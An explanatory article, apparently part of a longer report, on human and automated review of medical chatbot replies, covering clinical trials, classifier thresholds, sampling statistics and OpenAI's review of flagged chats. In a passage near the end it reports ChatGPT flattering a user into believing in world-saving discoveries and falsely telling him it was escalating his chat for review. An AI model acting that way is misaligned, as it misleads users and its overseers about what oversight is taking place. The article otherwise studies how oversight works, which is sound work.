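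### A physician watching the chat

In Google's next trial, the chatbot could discuss diagnoses directly with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults used AMIE before urgent care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston.

Up to five days before the appointment, each patient joined a video call, shared their screen and began typing to AMIE. A physician watched the whole chat with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians took turns in this role, one to each chat. AMIE asked about the complaint, then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to raise at the appointment. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

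- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the chat
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop

When the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, answering their concerns and correcting any errors the supervisor had noticed. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient at the appointment.

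No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors spoke to patients three times, either during the chat or at the end. They did so once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past operation was still to come.

Trained physicians read 100 real conversations from start to finish and stopped none of them, because they saw nothing they thought met the criteria. This is better evidence of AMIE's safety than a simulation could provide, but it is very little evidence of how well live supervision works, because the supervisors never had to step in. Nobody planted a dangerous reply to see whether they would notice it. They also knew they could correct a mistake in the debrief a few minutes later, which may have made them slower to interrupt.

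An uninterrupted chat also doesn't mean that AMIE was right. Eight weeks later, a panel used medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis had been on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and at the top for 55. The other ten patients had read a list that didn't include their final diagnosis. The supervisors may not have been able to know this, since some diagnoses depended on later tests. An incomplete list also isn't necessarily dangerous when a clinician will see the patient within days.

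The patients were also less likely than most chatbot users to run into trouble. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two more patients left the study mid-chat when one of these subjects came up. The patients knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the system or arguing with it. None of them needed to go to an emergency department, so the study didn't show whether AMIE would send someone who did, as the user with the racing heart would need it to. And 100 chats are too few to rule out a danger that arises in one chat out of a hundred.

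Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse than with ordinary care. A nationwide randomised study with the company Included Health was under way in August 2026.

Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat, however slowly the patient types, and some older patients took a long time. Many patients also needed help with the video call and screen sharing before they could start. The five supervisors who gave interviews said that the chats needed little intervention and that they mostly just observed. Such uneventful watching makes faults easier to miss.

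The debrief may have been the most useful part. A physician who had just read the entire conversation could correct errors in it before the patient left the call, without adding delay between turns. An operator could drop the live monitoring and keep the debrief by having a physician read the finished chat and then join the patient. But the patient would have to wait while the physician read, and nobody could interrupt a dangerous exchange.

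### A doctor's review within 15 minutes

Alan, a health and insurance company based in Paris, has let its members ask doctors medical questions by chat since 2020. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on Alan's members. Alan funded and ran the trial, and five of the paper's six authors work there.

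When a member asks a question, Mo restates it and lets the member choose between starting with Mo and waiting for a doctor. If the member chooses Mo, its answers appear within seconds. A general practitioner (GP) assigned to the conversation must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes by clicking one of four icons. The worst rating hides the message from the member, and the GP then has to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any point, and can contact the member directly if the matter is urgent. When the exchange with Mo ends, the GP reads all of it and writes to the member to confirm, add to or correct the advice.

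The trial ran for three weeks in September and October 2024. Members began 1,566 conversations during Mo's operating hours, but Mo classed 640 of them as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo in a random 474 of the remaining 926 conversations and left the other 452 to its doctors. Of the members offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 completed a conversation with it.

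The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. The GPs rated 95% of the complete conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, though they flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

The randomised part of the trial compared patients' experience, not safety. The safety figures come entirely from the GPs supervising Mo, so they include only the faults those GPs noticed. If the GPs noticed a third of the faults, as the physicians did in the simulation with planted errors, there would have been about 144 bad messages, not 48. The GPs may well have done better, since they had been answering such questions by chat for nearly three years on average. But measuring how many faults they missed would require planted faults or a second reading by someone else.

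Fifteen minutes is also a long time in a chat. In the group offered Mo, patients typically replied after about a minute, and Mo after 12 seconds. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, so a typical exchange might end within five minutes, about ten minutes before the GP's deadline for rating the first message. GPs may often have rated messages sooner. If they didn't, hiding a message would only have removed something the patient had already read, and the protection would have come from the GP's message at the end.

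The service was small enough that Alan could have had its doctors approve every message before release. The 1,566 conversations work out at about five an hour, and Mo sent about four messages an hour. Patients might not have minded the wait much. Those in the control group waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply from a doctor and rated their overall satisfaction at 4.42 out of 5, compared with 4.58 in the group offered Mo. However, only a fifth of patients gave ratings, and those in the control group took longer to reply themselves, so waiting may have made the conversations less fluent.

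Alan has since stopped reviewing every message. Under its terms of service dated 13 March, *Mo Beta Program* (2026), an automated system flags answers for Alan's healthcare professionals to review. These professionals also review a random sample of about 0.5% of Mo's answers. The terms still call this "real-time medical safety oversight". They also state that Mo does not provide diagnoses or treatment recommendations, although it can tailor its answers to the member's situation.

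Mo's role grew in the meantime. Alan's *Researching AI products*, published in November 2025, describes members sending Mo pictures of their skin and laboratory results. The 2024 trial had excluded conversations with attachments, so its good results don't cover these. Alan also reported that Mo accounted for 30% of the traffic to its video and phone consultations. The company presumably stopped reading every message because there were too many, and perhaps also because the trial had found so few bad ones. The trial's 95% applies to a service in which a doctor followed every conversation and wrote to every patient, which is no longer how Mo works.

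### Answers approved in advance

Clinicians can do the review before the conversation starts by writing or approving a set of answers. When a user asks a question, a language model picks the answer that fits best, and the software displays the stored text word for word. If no answer fits, the software shows the user a message saying so or sends the question to a person. The clinicians can then add that person's answer to the set.

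This lets one review cover many replies. Suppose three clinicians each spend half an hour on an answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot uses it 5,000 times. That takes about one second of a clinician's time per reply, and the clinicians check the answer far more carefully than a reviewer could in a minute. Preparing 1,000 such answers would take 1,500 hours. The 167 people needed to review every reply from the health chatbot would work that many hours in a single nine-hour shift.

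The clinicians approve the text, but nobody checks whether it suits the user who receives it. A user who mentioned kidney disease four messages ago might get an accurate answer about ibuprofen that was meant for people with healthy kidneys. The clinicians can guard against this by writing the exceptions into the answer ("do not take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease"), but users then have to spot the exception that applies to them. Answers that name every exception also get long, and people may stop reading them.

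Two approved answers could combine to cause the paracetamol overdose from the first section just as easily as two generated ones. Approved answers also go out of date. One based on old vaccination advice would mislead everyone who asked until someone changed it, so each answer needs a date by which a clinician must review it again.

The closest working example may be ASHABot, which Vedadi and colleagues describe. It is a WhatsApp chatbot that uses a language model to answer questions from community health workers in India. Questions it can't answer go to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer, and their answers improve the system's store of knowledge over time. ASHABot is only a partial precedent, because it doesn't simply choose from a fixed list and its users are health workers with at least some training.

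Chatbots with scripted replies are much older than language models, but there seems to be no trial of the modern version, in which a language model interprets whatever the user types and then picks from approved text. The most important thing to measure is how often the model picks the wrong answer. An operator could measure this before launch by having clinicians match a few thousand real questions to the approved answers and comparing their choices with the model's.

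### Comparing the four designs

Consider again the user with the racing heart and tight chest, whose symptoms the chatbot blames on anxiety.

With delayed advice, the user would answer questions about the symptoms and wouldn't read the word "anxiety" until a physician had approved it. The physician might well remove it, but the user would have no advice in the meantime. With live supervision, the user and a physician would both read the reassurance at once, and the physician could stop the chat or correct the reassurance in the debrief. Under Alan's original system, a GP might hide the message several minutes later and take over, but a reassured user might already have put the phone away. With approved answers, the user would see a text on chest tightness that clinicians had written with heart attacks in mind, if the model chose that text and not the one on anxiety.

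The table compares the designs more generally. The reviewer minutes are rough estimates for a conversation of ten replies, not results from the trials. They assume nine minutes to review a delayed-advice case, and a five-minute chat with a five-minute debrief for live supervision. For review within 15 minutes, they assume a minute per reply and three minutes for the closing message. For approved answers, they assume that two questions in ten need a person for a minute each, and they exclude the time spent preparing the answers.

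| Design | Delay for the user | Reviewer minutes per conversation | Text the user sees before a person has reviewed it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed advice (g-AMIE) | None for questions; advice waits for a physician | 9 | The interview, including any advice that slips through | 60 simulated scenarios with human comparison groups |
| Live supervision (Beth Israel) | None | 10 | All of it, though the supervisor reads along | 100 real patients, no control group |
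| Review within 15 minutes (Mo, 2024) | None | 13 | All of it, for up to 15 minutes | 926 real cases, 298 complete AI conversations; the supervising doctors judged safety |
| Approved answers | None if an answer fits; otherwise a wait for a person | 2 | None, but nobody checks the match | No direct trial; ASHABot is a partial precedent |

By these estimates, a thousand conversations an hour would require 150 clinicians working at any moment for delayed advice, 167 for live supervision and 217 for review within 15 minutes. Keeping a clinician on every conversation can therefore take at least as many people as reading every reply before release. It removes the wait between turns, but clinicians still have to do the reading. Using approved answers would take about 33 clinicians, although that depends heavily on how many questions the set covers. If half the questions needed a person, it would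 take 83.

The designs also differ in how well they suit speech. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describe a version of AMIE that holds real-time video consultations. Physicians rated it on a par with primary care physicians in simulated consultations. A GP who can hide written messages can't hide speech that the patient has already heard. Live supervision carries over fairly easily, since the supervisor can listen and interrupt. So does delayed advice, because the patient can talk to the system and receive the physician's message in writing afterwards.

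An operator could pair delayed advice with a pre-approved message on emergency signs, so a physician would need to approve only the advice specific to each user.

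## Automated screening before release, with people for the flagged cases

Even when only the advice waits for approval, a physician must read every conversation, so the number of physicians must grow with the traffic. An operator can avoid this by having software check every reply and send only the doubtful ones to people. The software is an output classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of good and bad replies. It scores each reply, and if the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the reply or sends it to a person. g-AMIE's program for catching stray medical advice worked in a similar way, except that it rewrote the text instead of blocking it or sending it to a person.

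### Holding text back or cutting it off

A classifier is fast enough for a live chat. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that reads a reply in chunks of about a sentence. In its tests, the average reply had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The comparison below of the three possible arrangements assumes that the model writes 50 tokens a second.

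| When the classifier checks | First text appears after | Reply is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| Once, when the reply is finished | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| After each chunk, while the model pauses | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| After each chunk, while the model writes the next | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

The last arrangement looks like the obvious choice. With *M* chunks, a checking time of *D* and a writing time of *g* per chunk, it adds only

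*D* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *g*),

which is 36 milliseconds unless the model writes faster than about 278 tokens a second.

But checking chunk by chunk means that the service may have to stop partway through a reply. Suppose the health chatbot writes "Ibuprofen is safe with most blood pressure tablets" and the classifier blocks the next sentence, which gets the exceptions wrong. The user then sees only the reassuring half of the answer. Some faults also aren't confined to one chunk. If the chatbot never asks about kidney disease, each sentence of its reply may be accurate, and the classifier can detect the omission only at the end, when the user has read everything.

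Holding the whole reply avoids both problems but delays it by about three seconds. People reading advice would probably accept that, since participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment tolerated 20 seconds well. The delay matters more when someone is following instructions step by step. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which such users worked 12% slower when instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% slower at three seconds. But an operator that wants a person to review flagged replies before release has to hold back the whole reply anyway.

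### What developers report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Its classifiers check both the user's message and the model's reply for dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement describes an automated test with 10,000 prompts written to extract such information. Of these, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers, a reduction of about 95%.

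In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. On the health chatbot's traffic, that rise would mean 38 more needless refusals an hour. The researchers estimated the cost increase by counting the tokens each classifier would process and generate, then pricing them at the rate for a model of that size. The output classifier costs little to run because it generates no tokens.

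Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, or five refusals an hour at the same volume. A light classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic says the system needs a fortieth of the computation of its baseline classifier. The newer system also evaluates each reply together with the conversation around it. A medical classifier would need to do the same to detect that two acceptable replies about paracetamol add up to an overdose.

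Detectors can take even less computing time if they read the model's internal signals instead of its finished text. *ROM* (2026) describes one that took 0.30% to 0.42% of the time for each step of text generation on one model, and less on another. It looks for overlong reasoning rather than harm, but a fault detector built the same way might take about as much time.

When OpenAI announced its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it reported that a monitor caught about 98.7% of the biological threats in conversations with testers. An operator can't work out how many reviewers to hire from that figure alone, because most flagged conversations will usually be false alarms.

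F1, the usual summary score in this research, combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how common faults are. A classifier that catches 90% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones scores 0.92 on a test set where half the replies are faulty, but 0.26 in a service where 1 in 100 is. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests a streaming classifier mainly by F1. It also measures false alarms separately, on harmless replies that share many words with harmful ones, and an operator would learn more from that number.

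All these safety classifiers are designed to detect forbidden content rather than bad medical advice. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores with each reply, but the scores cover subjects such as violence and self-harm, so a reply recommending a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner could pass. To catch it, a classifier would need the patient's details and a drug reference. The 90% and 5% used below are therefore assumptions, and may be generous.

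### Ten reviewers instead of 167

The health chatbot produces 10,000 replies an hour, of which 100 are faulty. The classifier flags 90 of the faulty replies and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 585 go to human reviewers. At a minute each, that keeps about ten reviewers busy. The other ten faulty replies go out each hour without human review.

Ten reviewers on duty would be too few, for the same reason that 167 were too few before. Erlang's formula gives an average wait of more than three and a half minutes with ten reviewers and about five seconds with 13. Most users never notice the queue, because 94% of replies skip it. But if flags fall at random, 45% of ten-reply conversations will include at least one pause of a minute or more, usually to review a reply that was fine.

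The reviewers won't catch every fault they are sent. If they catch 60%, they stop 54 of the 90, and 46 faulty replies reach users in total. A team of 167 reading everything at the same catch rate would let through 40. Routing therefore lets through six more faults an hour but needs about 157 fewer people. The gap in faults may be smaller, since about 15% of the flagged replies are faulty, and people miss fewer faults when faults are common. If this raised the reviewers' catch rate to 67%, routing would match reading everything.

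Eighty-five per cent of the flags are false, so reviewers might instead start dismissing them out of habit, as clinicians do with prescribing alerts. The operator would need to plant faults in the flagged queue to find out which effect is stronger.

Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. The next table assumes bell curves of equal width, as for the human reviewers earlier. It also assumes that the classifier flags 5% of sound replies when it catches 90% of faulty ones. The last column assumes that people catch 60% of the faulty replies they see.

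| Faulty replies flagged, of 100 | Sound replies flagged, of 9,900 | Reviewers busy at any moment | Faulty replies nobody sees | Faulty replies sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 1 | 50 | 70 |
| 80 | 184 | 4 | 20 | 52 |
| 90 | 495 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| 95 | 990 | 18 | 5 | 43 |
| 99 | 2,715 | 47 | 1 | 41 |

Lowering the threshold from the 90% row to the 99% row takes 37 more people and stops about five more faulty replies. The operator would probably do better to keep the 585 flags and give reviewers three minutes for each, enough to open a drug reference. That would take 29 people. If the extra time raised the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80%, 28 faulty replies would go out, fewer than if 167 people skimmed every reply.

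Operators can also easily save money by raising the threshold. If they are short of staff on a busy evening, doing so clears the queue within minutes. More faulty replies then go out without a reviewer seeing them, and the logs don't record them as missed.

### When software should ask a person

Computer scientists studied when a machine should hand a case to a person long before chatbots existed. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) concerns machines that recognise patterns such as printed letters. Chow's rule is to hand over a case when the harm of an error, multiplied by the machine's chance of making one, exceeds the burden of a review. If the harm is 20 times the burden, the machine should hand over every case in which it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

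The rule says nothing about whether the person will do any better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to take the person's own mistakes into account when it decides whether to defer. For the health chatbot, let *q* be the chance that a particular reply is faulty, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *s* the share of sound replies the reviewer spoils, and *w* the cost of a review as a fraction of the harm from one faulty reply. If a spoiled reply does as much harm as any other faulty one, review is worthwhile when

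*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *s* + *w*.

With *s* at 1% and *w* at 2%, a reviewer who catches 60% of faults should see only replies with more than about a 5% chance of being faulty. For a reviewer who catches a third of them, the threshold is nearly 9%. Weaker reviewers should therefore get fewer replies, though an anxious operator might send them more.

Deferral of this kind has done well on medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, trained a system on past cases to choose between an AI's reading and a clinician's. On data from British breast screening, it cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians had read those scans in the ordinary way, without knowing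 that a computer had flagged them as difficult, so the result doesn't account for any automation bias. The system could also learn from each scan's eventual diagnosis, whereas few operators of conversational AI find out what happened to a user who reported a racing heart.

The easiest signal to use for routing replies to human reviewers is the model's own confidence. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and it can also state how confident it is. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks tended to be overconfident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training, but less so after the further training that made it a useful assistant. *Can LLMs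 Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models also tended to overstate their confidence when asked. Newer models may well be better calibrated.

The operator needs confidence scores that differ between good and bad replies, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that. If the health chatbot attached 99% confidence to every reply, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 1 in 100 is faulty, but the scores wouldn't help the operator choose which replies to check.

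In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tried to detect invented answers by asking a model the same question several times and comparing what the answers meant. They found that answers whose meaning kept changing were more likely to be invented. This method takes several times the computing, and it can't find a mistake that the model makes every time, such as repeating outdated vaccination advice it has learned. It also can't detect that a chatbot never thought to ask a relevant question, such as whether a nauseous patient might be pregnant.

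### What happens to a flagged chat

The large AI companies already route flagged conversations to people, though mostly to catch dangerous users, and after the replies have gone out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for threats of violence:

1. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or an account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of earlier behaviour.
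3. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
4. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on hard ones.
5. If there is an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police.

OpenAI's descriptions of the second step vary. The April post states that trained personnel assess flagged conversations, whereas *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that staff "may review flagged content". For sexual abuse of children, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it, so they don't see what the classifier misses.

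OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews threats and can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group reading disturbing chats can't keep up. This is plausible given ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts. If classifiers flagged 1 in 100,000, and each flagged prompt took five minutes to read in context, about 87 people would have to be reading at any given time.

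The worst known failure came after people had read the chats. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), survivors suing the company allege that its software flagged the suspect's account for planning an attack about eight months before the shooting, that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed this and deactivated the account instead. The suspect then opened another account.

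OpenAI disputes parts of this. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, rejected as "absolutely false" the suits' claim that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was involved in the original decision. But Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes a letter in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the suspect's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

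If the survivors' account is right, the classifier's flag was correct and the reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, so a better catch rate wouldn't have helped. OpenAI now describes its criteria for telling the police as flexible, so that a user need not have named a target, a method and a time.

Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to charges. Some referrals may have been mistaken. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats about killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error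 rates.

Anthropic also reports users to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

Human review seems patchier when the chatbot's own replies are the problem. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that he had made world-saving discoveries. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks asked to report the conversation, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the chat for review by OpenAI. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old and reported 20 harmful replies through OpenAI's form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to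 respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

OpenAI says it may notify parents when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the safeguards had failed to alert them.

People also read chats for other reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes staff reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models. So an operator can truthfully say that humans look at conversations even if they aren't checking whether the advice is safe.

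### Whether routing satisfies a review rule

In the running example, people review 585 replies an hour and software alone passes the other 9,415. Those 9,415 would violate a rule requiring human review of every reply, however good the classifier is. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. By that standard, an operator couldn't claim that clinicians judged all 9,415 replies when they chose the threshold.

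Anthropic's clause leads to the same result for high-risk recommendations. Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards that may block outputs, but describes them separately and doesn't accept them in place of the qualified person. A classifier can still help an operator comply if it sorts replies by subject, sending every individual medical recommendation to a clinician and letting general information through. It would then have to detect advice, which is probably easier than detecting errors. Any recommendation it missed would still breach the policy if released without review.

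Sending only flagged replies to a human reviewer could well satisfy looser rules, such as OpenAI's usage policies and, once it applies, Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In California, a medical practice could drop the AI disclaimer only for replies that a provider had read. A disclaimer that appeared and disappeared during a chat would confuse patients, so the practice would presumably display it throughout.

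The stricter rule doesn't necessarily protect users better. Suppose 3,000 of the health chatbot's hourly replies are individual recommendations, and they contain 80 of the 100 faults. Reading them all at a minute each takes 50 clinicians, who stop 48 faults at a 60% catch rate, leaving 52 to go out across the service. If reviewers instead read only the replies a classifier flags as possibly faulty, ten reviewers are enough and 46 faults go out. That result assumes the classifier finds 90% of medical faults, which each operator would need to test on its own traffic. But even an operator whose tests confirmed the figure would break Anthropic's policy by using the classifier to choose which replies to review.

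## What reviewing a sample can show

An operator can test whether its classifier finds 90% of medical faults only by having people read some of the replies that the classifier passed. They can estimate how many faults it missed from a sample of those replies, much as pollsters estimate public opinion from a sample of people.

At 10,000 replies an hour, the health chatbot sends 240,000 replies a day, of which 2,400 are faulty. Suppose clinicians read 300 of the day's replies, picked at random, which takes five hours at a minute each. The sample should include about 3 faulty replies. But any given faulty reply has a 300 in 240,000 chance of being in the sample, or 0.125%, so about 2,397 of the 2,400 go unread.

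### When the sample is clean

Suppose the clinicians read *n* replies and find nothing wrong. If the true fault rate is *f*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest fault rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, so

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, which leaves

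*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean replies the upper bound is 1%, which is also the health chatbot's actual fault rate. Its operator would see no faults in the sample on about one day in 20, while 2,400 faulty replies went out as usual. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean replies. The 95% applies to the method, meaning that an operator that used the rule on many samples would set the bound too low at most about one time in 20.

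### When the sample contains faults

If the clinicians find 3 faults in 300 replies, the best estimate of the fault rate is 1%. The margin-of-error formula given earlier for planted faults works badly with so few faults and puts the lower limit below zero. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 500 to 6,900 faulty replies a day. After a month of such samples, with 90 faults in 9,000 replies, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%, provided the operator hasn't changed the model in the meantime.

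The precision of the estimate depends on how many replies the clinicians read, and hardly at all on what share of the traffic those replies make up. The EDPS's example rate of 10% would mean reading 24,000 of the health chatbot's replies a day, far more than the operator needs for a good estimate. At the small hospital service with 20 replies an hour, 10% is 48 replies a day, and even if the clinicians found no faults in a day's sample, the true fault rate could still be 6%. A rule that sets a percentage therefore makes large services review more replies than they need to, while small services review too few.

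These figures assume that the operator picks each reply separately. Since a clinician has to read the conversation to judge a reply, it is tempting to pick 30 conversations and judge all ten replies in each. But one mistake often leads to another. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.1, the 300 replies are worth only about

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158

separate ones, and a clean sample allows a fault rate of 1.9%.

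### Reading more of the risky conversations

With a plain random sample, clinicians spend nearly all their time on sound replies. The operator can instead have them read more of the risky replies and then correct for the oversampling. The classifier from the previous section, which finds 90% of faults, splits a day's traffic into 14,040 flagged replies with 2,160 faults and 225,960 unflagged replies with 240. If the clinicians read 150 replies from each group, they should find about 23 faults among the flagged replies and usually none among the rest.

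Dividing 23 by 300 gives a fault rate of 7.7%, nearly eight times the true one. The correction, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is to divide each fault by the chance that its reply had of entering the sample:

estimated number of faulty replies = sum of 1/π over the faults found,

where π is that chance. Each flagged reply had a 1 in 93.6 chance, so the 23 faults stand for about 2,150. Each fault found among the unflagged replies would stand for another 1,506. The standard error falls from 0.57 percentage points to 0.30, which a plain random sample would need more than 1,000 replies to match.

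On about 85% of days, the clinicians will find no faults in the unflagged half of the sample, and the day's estimate will leave out every fault the classifier missed. Even if all 150 of those replies are clean, the fault rate among unflagged replies could still be 2%, or about 4,500 faulty replies a day. At 150 unflagged replies a day, the clinicians would find roughly one missed fault a week, so they would need months to establish that the classifier catches 90% of faults rather than 80%. An operator that stopped sampling unflagged replies to save time could never establish this.

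### Stopping early

Clinicians may not need to review the whole sample if the first few replies are bad enough. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets inspectors stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the operator can tolerate a fault rate of 1% but not one of 3%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each faulty reply in the sample adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, and each sound reply adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02. The operator raises the alarm if the score reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, and passes the chatbot if it falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chance of each kind of wrong verdict to about 5%.

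A chatbot passes after 145 replies with no faults, and each fault delays the pass by about 54 replies. Three faults in the first 20 replies trigger an alarm immediately. On average, the test needs roughly 290 replies if the true fault rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 520.

If a software update pushed the health chatbot's fault rate to 3%, a team that read 300 replies spread over each day would therefore notice after about 16 hours on average. By then the chatbot would have sent about 4,800 faulty replies.

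The operator has to set the limits in advance. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every reply and stops when the result is favorable, it will reach a wrong conclusion much more than 5% of the time.

### When the reviewers miss faults

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the clinicians recognise every fault they read. If their catch rate is *c*, and they wrongly mark a share *s* of sound replies as faulty, the fault rate they report will be

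*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *s*.

Solving for *f* gives the true rate:

*f* = (reported rate − *s*) / (*c* − *s*).

When *s* is zero, three faults reported in 300 replies imply a true fault rate of 1.7% if the clinicians catch 60% of faults, or 3% if they catch a third, as the physicians in the portal-message simulation did. The rule of three becomes 3/(*n* × *c*), so if the clinicians report no faults in 300 replies, the upper limit on the true rate is 1.7% or 3% at those catch rates, rather than 1%.

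False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. Clinicians who caught 60% of faults but wrongly objected to just 1 in 100 sound replies would report a fault rate of about 1.6%, and most of the faults they reported would be false alarms. A second clinician could check each reported fault, which would take little time because there are only a few a day. The catch rate is harder to estimate, and the uncertainty from estimating it with planted faults widens the final interval further.

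### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, starts with reviewers approving everything and later has them read only a sample. Since January 2026, Doctronic's chatbot has handled prescription renewals, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. A state programme lets officials suspend such rules for a limited trial.

The patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in their health. The software also checks a national database of prescriptions. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

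The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. They provide for three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
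3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first 250 patients, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement supports the first version, since it refers to 250 patients "processed through the system" and sets no separate count for each class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the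 move.

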